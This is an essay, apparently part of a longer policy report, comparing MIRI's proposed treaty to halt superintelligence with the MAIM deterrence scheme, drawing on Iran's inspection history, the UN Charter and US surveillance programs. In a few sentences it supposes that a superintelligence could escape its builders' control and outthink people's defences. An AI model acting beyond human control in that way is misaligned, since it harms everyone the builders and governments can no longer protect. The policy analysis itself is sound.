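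Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that capable states would threaten sabotage anyway, because none would stand by while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. On this view, governments can choose only whether to manage the threats, and stabilizing measures could turn an impulse to attack into deterrence. The argument is persuasive as a case for hotlines and inspections, but less persuasive as a reason to prefer MAIM to a treaty, since a treaty could include the same measures and also define what counts as a violation.

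The two schemes are more alike in practice than they look. If the United States suspected China of cheating on MIRI's treaty, a Chinese veto would block the council, and the United States would have to choose between doing nothing and acting alone. MIRI's paper acknowledges that deterrence is central to its design. The treaty would add to deterrence an agreed limit and much better information about whether anyone had crossed it.

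### What happened to inspections in Iran

MIRI's draft cites Iran as a precedent for Protective Actions. The UN sanctioned Iran over its nuclear program, and the United States and Israel reportedly used Stuxnet, a computer worm, to destroy many of its centrifuges around 2010. A 2015 agreement then capped uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched far beyond the cap and restricted inspectors' access.

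Inspectors could still measure much of what Iran was doing. Radio Farda reported their estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent in mid-June 2025, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. On June 12, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing that day. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* that nobody has inspected the plant and that the agency still can't confirm where it is.

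The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on June 22, 2025. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month. Iran soon passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. By November, inspectors had regained some access and visited several undamaged sites, but none of the bombed ones.

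A second war began in February 2026, and the United States and Israel struck nuclear sites again. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that by November 2026 inspectors could visit only the Bushehr power plant. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said they could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and the United States had met Iran's demands. The IAEA has not been able to track the enriched uranium for about 18 months. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this is a failure of monitoring, not evidence that Iran has diverted the material to a weapon.

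Supporters of force can also draw on this history. Inspectors recorded Iran's enrichment for years without stopping it. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, saw no sign in October 2026 that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. The strikes seem to have set back the part of the program that depends on large buildings, but they left the world knowing less about the part that can be moved by truck.

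An attack on an AI program could have the same result. A bombed data center would take a long time to replace, but the owner might have moved some chips beforehand, and a copy of a model's weights is far easier to hide than 440 kg of uranium. The country might then expel the inspectors and disconnect the sensors that monitored its other data centers. An attacker would therefore need to be confident that it could destroy nearly everything at once, or that it knew where the rest had gone.

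The draft treaty has a related gap. Protective Actions must end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, or verifies that the country has surrendered or destroyed its chips. Both normally require inspectors in the country, and the attack may have driven them out. The attacker can also declare the threat over, but other members would have to take its word.

Force may also discourage honest declarations. The draft gathers chips in declared facilities partly because this makes them "easier to surveil and disable if necessary". A government that expects an attack could reasonably see the chip register as a list of targets. Iran's case alone can't show how strong this effect would be, since Iran had restricted inspections before it was bombed. The partial return of inspectors there in late 2025 suggests that access can recover if the attacks stop. But Iraq kept inspectors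 out for nearly four years after the bombing of December 1998.

### The UN Charter's limits on force

The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other, so MAIM has a legal problem even if nobody attacks. Espionage probably doesn't count as force, and most lawyers think slipping bad data into a training run wouldn't either. A cyberattack that physically destroyed a power plant probably would count.

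The UN Charter allows force if the Security Council authorizes it, or in self-defense under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". MIRI's draft relies on Article 51 and adds that self-defense against superintelligence may require acting first. Some governments accept a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but training a model is not an armed attack. The draft would let a member act when forbidden AI work, rather than an attack, is imminent, even if any harm from that work is years away.

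When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and called it self-defense, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the strike and said Iraq was entitled to redress. Members of an AI treaty could promise not to treat each other's Protective Actions as aggression, but they could not make that promise for a country that had never joined. Treaties don't bind states that haven't consented to them, and the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

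Supporters might answer that the UN Charter's drafters did not foresee a technology that could kill everyone without an armed attack. If so, the Security Council offers a more legitimate route, because it can impose binding sanctions or authorize force against any state. The United States and China are both permanent members, so an agreement between them would remove two of the five possible vetoes. They would still need nine votes in all and no veto from Russia, Britain or France, which can be hard to get. In October 2026, even the vote to put Iran's nuclear program on the agenda split the council, with 11 members in favor and Russia and China against.

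### Countries that would lose their chips

Under the draft treaty, other countries would accept limits that the United States and China could change without their agreement. In return, members could buy chips and make them under supervision. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a similar exchange, in which states without nuclear weapons give up the right to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. It has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew and built nuclear weapons.

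Some of the governments most likely to object to an AI treaty are open to regulation but resist dependence on other countries. In September 2026, more than 20 national leaders, not including those of the United States or China, called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026) reports that French President Emmanuel Macron told the UN General Assembly that nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers, and proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model. He also wants every region to have its own computing power and be able to audit the models it uses, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

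Macron's project would be a hard case for both schemes. An advanced model would need far more than 10^24 operations, so under MIRI's treaty its builders would be presumed to be pursuing superintelligence. If France stayed outside the treaty, any member could in principle sabotage the data center. Under MAIM, rivals would leave the project alone until one of them felt threatened. Smaller countries would have more freedom than under the treaty, but no rule to rely on. France has nuclear weapons and allies, so an attack on it seems very unlikely. A poorer country with the same project would have less protection, and enforcement that spared France but not Brazil would seem to favor powerful countries.

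The case for overriding such objections is that superintelligence built in Paris would endanger people in Brasília as much as superintelligence built in California. If so, each country has a claim to be protected from the others' projects and an equally good claim to a say in how the protection works. A larger council would help, as would a right for outsiders to contest an accusation before anyone acts on it, though both would slow decisions that are meant to be fast under the draft.

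### American and Chinese diplomacy in late 2026

Neither government has accepted anything like these proposals. President Trump told the General Assembly on September 22 that the United States would not accept international control of AI, and dismissed the idea as a "globalist scheme". *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight.

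Two days later Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The channel would help under either scheme, because a government could ask about a suspicious project before attacking it. But Trump ruled out slowing down, and he did not want to give China the access that inspections would require. He said the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports.

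The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on the need for what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum" guardrails. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. As reported, none of these commitments limits training or lets either country check what the other is doing.

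The clearest call in Congress for inspections comes from Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. In September he proposed a treaty that would ban recursive self-improvement and monitor the leading AI laboratories. He wrote to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to ask, among other things, whether they would accept inspections by a nongovernmental agency under such a treaty. VirasoroVirtual's *Ro Khanna pide un tratado entre EE.UU. y China* (2026) reports that Khanna did not expect full answers, and that the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, doubted China would honor a deal.

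At an unofficial hearing in early December, where MIRI's chief executive testified, Khanna again called for a global pause on self-improving AI and artificial general intelligence, with compulsory kill switches, audits and "robust verification". He conceded that a comprehensive treaty "will not happen tomorrow" with Trump in the White House, according to EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*. He did not want to wait two years for the next president, so he also proposed narrower steps, beginning with protecting the internet from AI-enabled attacks.

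Chip denial, the first step in MIRI's sequence, is already American policy, but its main target is China, which would have to help enforce the treaty. Washington tightened its chip controls days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. To carry out the draft treaty, the two governments would have to stop using chips against each other and jointly withhold them from states that do not join.

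## Emergency surveillance and the risk of abusive state power

A government that enforced an AI moratorium would gain powers over its own citizens as well as over foreign states. It could use a register of chips or a list of researchers for other purposes, and keep both after the danger had passed. Supporters of strict enforcement reply that some dangers are worse than an intrusive government.

### The case for watching everyone

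The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, gave that reply its most general form. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. A white ball is a technology that greatly improves life. A black ball is one that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it" (quoted in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay). Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes partly to luck. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and a large industry. If anyone could have made them from household objects, some of the world's billions of people would have used them.

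His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will reach a level at which devastation is almost certain unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things nearly everyone opposes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate on global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause a catastrophe on purpose. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

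If the hypothesis is true, humanity could give up dangerous technology, change people's motives, or build much stronger policing and global governance. Bostrom doubts the first two would be enough in general. To show how far policing might have to go, he imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the encrypted recordings in real time and alerts human officers to suspicious behavior so they can intervene before a crime.

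A press summary reposted as *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity* puts the cost at $140 per tag, or less than 1 percent of world output in total. Tagging all 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost about $1.1 trillion. That is less than 1 percent of world output adjusted for price differences between countries, but slightly more than 1 percent at market exchange rates. Either way, a determined group of rich countries could pay for it.

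The tag was a thought experiment. A reader of the draft, commenting on a forum post also called *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, predicted that journalists would mistake it for a recommendation. Bostrom claims only that surveillance and global governance would protect against many kinds of catastrophe, and that the strength of this reason for them depends on how probable the hypothesis is. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* was "a little sloppy" on this point, as its author conceded in the comments. Bostrom also warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority control private life. A system that a government builds for emergencies and leaves switched off is still a risk, because a later government could switch it on.

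### The premises an AI ban needs

Supporters of an AI ban have to accept part of this argument. They must believe that superintelligence would be disastrous by default, and that some company or government will build it unless somebody can stop them all. They therefore need the stronger global governance that Bostrom describes, or at least an agreement between the leading states.

Advocates of an AI ban don't need Bostrom's premise that some people want to destroy the world. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is a good objection to making everyone wear a surveillance tag, but it hardly affects the case for a ban, because a developer who expects a safe and profitable product could cause a catastrophe by mistake.

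Enforcing a ban on AI development does not require universal monitoring as long as a forbidden model takes thousands of chips to train. If a home computer became enough, Bostrom's argument for monitoring everyone, which concerns a bomb that anyone could make at home, would apply in full. Someone who accepts the ban but rejects Bostrom's surveillance tag is therefore relying on the hardware requirement staying high. The research limits in MIRI's draft treaty are meant to keep it high.

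### The telephone records of nearly everyone

The United States has run a surveillance program that covered most of its population. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency to collect telephone records in bulk, and he renewed that authority every 30 to 45 days. In May 2006 the government moved the program under the authority of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which met in secret and normally heard only the government's side.

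The new legal basis was Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to an authorized investigation. The government argued that every American's calling records were relevant because analysts might later find a terrorist's calls among them. The secret court agreed and renewed its approval about every 90 days. According to the *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent bipartisan agency, no judge on that court wrote a full explanation for the approval until August 2013.

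The public learned of the program in June 2013, when *The Guardian* printed an order that the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. It required a Verizon company to hand over, every day, the details of all its customers' calls, including local ones. The records gave the numbers, times and durations of calls but not what people said. Even so, the Second Circuit's *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015) observes that a call to a hotline can reveal that someone is a victim of rape or is thinking of suicide.

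The NSA kept the records for five years, with strict rules for searching them. One of 22 officials first had to find a reasonable suspicion that a particular number was connected with terrorism. An analyst could then see that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number has *c* new contacts, a search of *h* steps reaches

*c*^*h*

numbers at the last step. The board's example used 75 contacts and three steps, so one search reached 75^3, or about 420,000 numbers. At that rate, the roughly 300 numbers the NSA searched in 2012 would have led to more than 120 million others, though overlaps between the searches would lower the total.

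From 2012 the court let the NSA run these searches automatically and put the results in a separate database. Analysts could search that database for any valid intelligence purpose, without the suspicion required for the original searches, and the court did not require the NSA to log the analysts' searches.

### What the program achieved

The board, which had access to classified files, rated the program's value as "minimal". It could not find one case in which the program had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States. In seven years the program had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Mostly it gave investigators more leads on people they already knew about, or reassurance that a foreign plot had no American connection.

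The board found no evidence that officials had deliberately abused the records to any significant degree. It worried more about what a future government could do with them, and about lawful activity that people would give up, such as a source calling a journalist.

It also concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The records had no link to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and calling all of them relevant made the word meaningless. The law covered records a company already had, not a daily supply of new ones, and it gave this power to the FBI rather than the NSA. In *Statement of David Medine* (2014), the board's chairman told Congress that all five members had agreed on ten of the board's twelve recommendations. Two members dissented from the other two, including the one to end the program.

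A year later the government had still not ended the program, Common Dreams (2015) reported. In May 2015 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, ruled in a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The government admitted that most of the records had nothing to do with terrorism but argued that they might help the NSA find relevant ones later, according to Steptoe's *Second Circuit Declares NSA's Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful*. The court rejected that argument. It did not decide whether the program also violated the Constitution, and it did not order an immediate stop, according to Justia's *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015).

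Section 215 was due to expire on June 1, 2015, which put pressure on Congress to act. The USA Freedom Act, which became law the next day, ended the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records after a six-month transition. Telephone companies kept the records, and the government needed the court's approval to request records within two steps of a particular number. The act also directed the court to publish its important opinions, at least in summary, and to hear from independent lawyers on new legal questions.

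The narrower program still collected hundreds of millions of records a year. In 2018 the NSA deleted everything it had gathered under the new system because companies had sent records it had no right to receive. It shut the program down the next year, and the legal authority expired in March 2020. The reform therefore ended a program that had taken some privacy from nearly everyone and added little security, but the act came almost 14 years after that program began.

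### Section 702 after its expiry date

Another surveillance law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, has produced better results but carries a more persistent risk of abuse. It lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners outside the United States from American communications companies without a separate court order for each person. They had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect the American's messages too, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant.

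Officials of both parties consider the program very useful. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026) says it contributed to 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing. LEX 18's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* reports that officials say it helped them find the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri, whom the United States killed in 2022. The contrast with Section 215 favors starting surveillance from particular targets over gathering everything and looking for targets later.

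But FBI analysts also used the collected messages to look into Americans involved in the January 6 riot and the racial justice protests of 2020. They also looked into 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to a coalition of civil liberties groups cited in Common Dreams' *Coalition Says Don't Renew Spying Power in NDAA*. Congress created the program to fight terrorism, but agencies now also use it against drug trafficking and hackers, the Electronic Privacy Information Center complains in Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026). The secret court approved a new certification for counternarcotics in 2025, ExecutiveGov reports. Each extension was easy to defend because drug trafficking and hacking are serious crimes, but Congress had originally accepted the intrusion because of terrorism.

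After new restrictions, the FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. These figures may be too low. *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* reports that in March 2026 the secret court objected to filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals or records. Searches of this kind would not appear in the annual count, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* The court still approved another year of surveillance. The government's own deadline for reviewing the ruling for release passed on September 13, and the government had not published it by early November.

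Congress let Section 702 expire on June 12, 2026. Many Democrats had refused to extend it after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official who had pursued some of Trump's opponents over alleged mortgage fraud, as acting intelligence director. Collection continued after the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire, which the Brennan Center says will happen in March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

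Some lawmakers want to restore the law through the annual defense bill, which also carries the Chip Security Act. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include it. Opponents say including it would deny them a separate vote on requiring warrants for searches of Americans' data. In February 2025, a federal district court became the first court to rule that the Constitution already requires such warrants, and the case is now on appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*.

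### Which would concentrate power more

The MIRI paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts that governments could use the centralized chips, monitored training and tracking of researchers it proposes to impose authoritarian rule. But it argues that the alternative is worse. Without a halt, a private company, perhaps working with a government, would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company could control it, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would have an economic and military advantage that nobody could challenge, possibly forever. A halt would give societies time to decide who should hold such power.

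This is a serious argument, since citizens can vote out a government that spies on them but might be unable to remove someone who controlled a superintelligence. But it applies only if somebody can control one. MIRI's main reason for a halt is that nobody knows how to do that, and in that case its builders would lose power along with everyone else. The comparison with a private dictatorship is therefore most relevant to readers who are more optimistic than MIRI about controlling AI.

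The paper also plays down the novelty of its measures by pointing out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans. That shows such powers are possible, but the telephone program is a reason to be wary of them. The paper doesn't resolve the risk that one of the governments enforcing the ban might decide to build superintelligence for itself. That government would start with a large advantage, because it would know where all the chips were and would have removed its private competitors. The main protection against this in MIRI's scheme is monitoring by the other superpower.

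Critics reject the comparison more fundamentally. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) that a worldwide system of AI control could itself become a grave threat to freedom. He prefers flexible standards, existing law, and continued communication between governments and researchers. His argument is stronger against the most ambitious schemes, such as Bostrom's panopticon, than against a rule that covers a few dozen companies. His alternatives also depend on developers' cooperation, so they would do little to stop one who refused.

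In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the premise that superintelligence calls for exceptional measures. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations adapt slowly. If so, drastic measures against superintelligence would do more harm than good. They object especially to restricting powerful AI to a few organizations, which would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if those organizations failed. They would rather make society resilient, for example by strengthening computer security and the screening of orders for dangerous biological materials.

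Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They now call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep growing quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still don't assume this will lead to superintelligence, and they call resilience the most neglected defense. Resilience is useful whoever is right about superintelligence. MIRI answers that some attacks will be much cheaper than the defense against them, and that no amount of preparation would protect people from an AI that outthinks them.

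MIRI's paper cites *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier, on the concentration of power. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" between a state too strong for society to restrain and one too weak to keep order. It argues that advanced AI could push a country out of that corridor in either direction. A government could use AI to watch everyone and to replace officials who might refuse an unjust order. AI could also make companies or armed groups so capable that the state could no longer govern them.

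Their framework helps explain why neither side can win the argument by citing the other's worst case. A moratorium would reduce the danger from private groups by strengthening the state just as AI made surveillance cheaper. Freedom tags would once have needed many officers to monitor them, but software could now do much of that work. The paper recommends technical protections for privacy, human oversight of automated decisions, and rules that officials can adapt as AI changes.

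How long the powers would last also matters, because MIRI's halt might continue for decades. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that some government turns the monitoring system against its opponents. The chance of this happening at least once in 30 years is then 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 percent. Someone who thinks the AI race has an even chance of ending in extinction or permanent dictatorship might accept that risk, but someone who puts the chance at 1 percent would not, especially if the abuse could also become permanent.

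### Safeguards against misuse

MIRI's paper suggests three protections: a narrow scope, shared control by several countries, and openness. Expiry dates and court review are also common suggestions. Section 215 formally had some version of most of these protections, so its history is a good test of them.

Its scope was narrow until the government interpreted the word "relevant" broadly. Numerical limits are harder to reinterpret. Officials would struggle to argue that a laptop is a cluster of more than 16 H100s, but they could easily argue that a paper on better search engines would "materially advance" AI. The draft treaty's compute limits are safer in this respect than its research ban or the Sanders bill's ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The limits would lose this advantage if officials could lower them without a vote.

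Narrow limits also have to cover how officials use information after they collect it. The NSA needed suspicion for the first search of the telephone records but not for later searches of the results. An AI law could allow agencies to use chip locations and data center logs only to enforce the limits on AI, require them to delete the information after a fixed period, and bar them from passing it to tax inspectors, immigration officers or the police. Exceptions for serious crimes would be tempting, and Section 702's spread to drug cases suggests that they would multiply.

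The approaching expiry of Section 215 helped to force a reform in 2015. Before that, Congress had extended the section twice while the telephone program was running, without a public debate about bulk collection, because the government had kept its interpretation of the law secret. Surveillance can also outlast the law that authorized it. Section 702 expired in June 2026, but surveillance under it could continue for another nine months. An expiry clause in an AI law would therefore need to end existing orders as well as the power to issue new ones. Supporters of a moratorium might object that a lapse could let a dangerous training run go ahead. Congress could address that concern by keeping the ban in force and letting only the most intrusive enforcement powers expire.

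Courts were a better check on surveillance when they heard both sides in public than when they heard only one in secret. The secret court approved the telephone program 41 times between 2006 and 2015. An ordinary appeals court found the program unlawful the first time it heard a challenge from people whose records the NSA had collected. No customer could have brought that case before the leak. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government was monitoring them. A law on AI enforcement could avoid this problem by requiring officials to tell people afterward that they had been investigated, and by giving companies and researchers an independent lawyer in any secret hearing.

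Public disclosure did the most to end the telephone program, but that disclosure came from an illegal leak. The oversight board usefully distinguished secret operations from secret law. The government can hide which building it plans to inspect, but the public should know what the law allows inspectors to do. Under a moratorium, officials could publish every limit, every court opinion that interprets it, and the yearly number of inspections, interviews and searches. The Section 702 figures show that someone independent also has to check how officials count. A treaty might make this openness harder, because governments could promise each other to keep declarations confidential.

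Shared control also has a mixed record. The president, the secret court and the intelligence committees of Congress all had a part in the telephone program, but people involved in a secret program don't always scrutinize it well. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was more critical once it began work, but it had no members from early 2008 until August 2012, and its chairman took office about a week before the Snowden leaks. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it unable to do much of its normal work. A future oversight body would need members whom a president can't easily dismiss, and perhaps a rule that the most intrusive powers lapse when it has too few members to meet.

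If the inspections worked, joint control by the United States and China would prevent either country from secretly exempting itself. It would protect citizens less, because neither government has much reason to object if the other uses the list of AI researchers to watch dissidents at home, and each might even help the other do so.

Doubts about its effectiveness finally discredited the telephone program. The board held that intrusion on this scale needs "a strong showing of efficacy", and the program could not meet that standard. An AI enforcement agency would find it harder to meet, because an absence of disasters could mean either that a ban had worked or that it had been unnecessary. But the agency could still measure how well its methods detect violations. An independent team could, for example, hide small, authorized violations in data centers and publish how many the inspectors found.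 If interviews with researchers never led to a violation that chip records had missed, Congress would have a good reason to end the interviews and keep the records.

### What polls have asked

Polls find broad support for limits on AI. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for such limits, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. In a Gallup survey that year, conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development.

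Neither question mentioned how a government would enforce the limits. No major poll appears to have asked Americans whether they would accept a national register of AI chips, compulsory interviews with scientists, Chinese inspectors in American data centers, or software that scans what people ask a chatbot. Someone could sincerely want a ban on superintelligence and still oppose all four of these measures.

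Public opinion on the telephone program suggests that people could support limits on AI and still oppose the surveillance used to enforce them. In July 2013, a month after the first leaks, the Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of Americans approved of the government's collection of telephone and internet data as part of its anti-terrorism efforts, and 44 percent disapproved. By January 2014, 40 percent approved and 53 percent disapproved. Americans still wanted protection from terrorism, but they had learned more from further disclosures about how the government was providing it.
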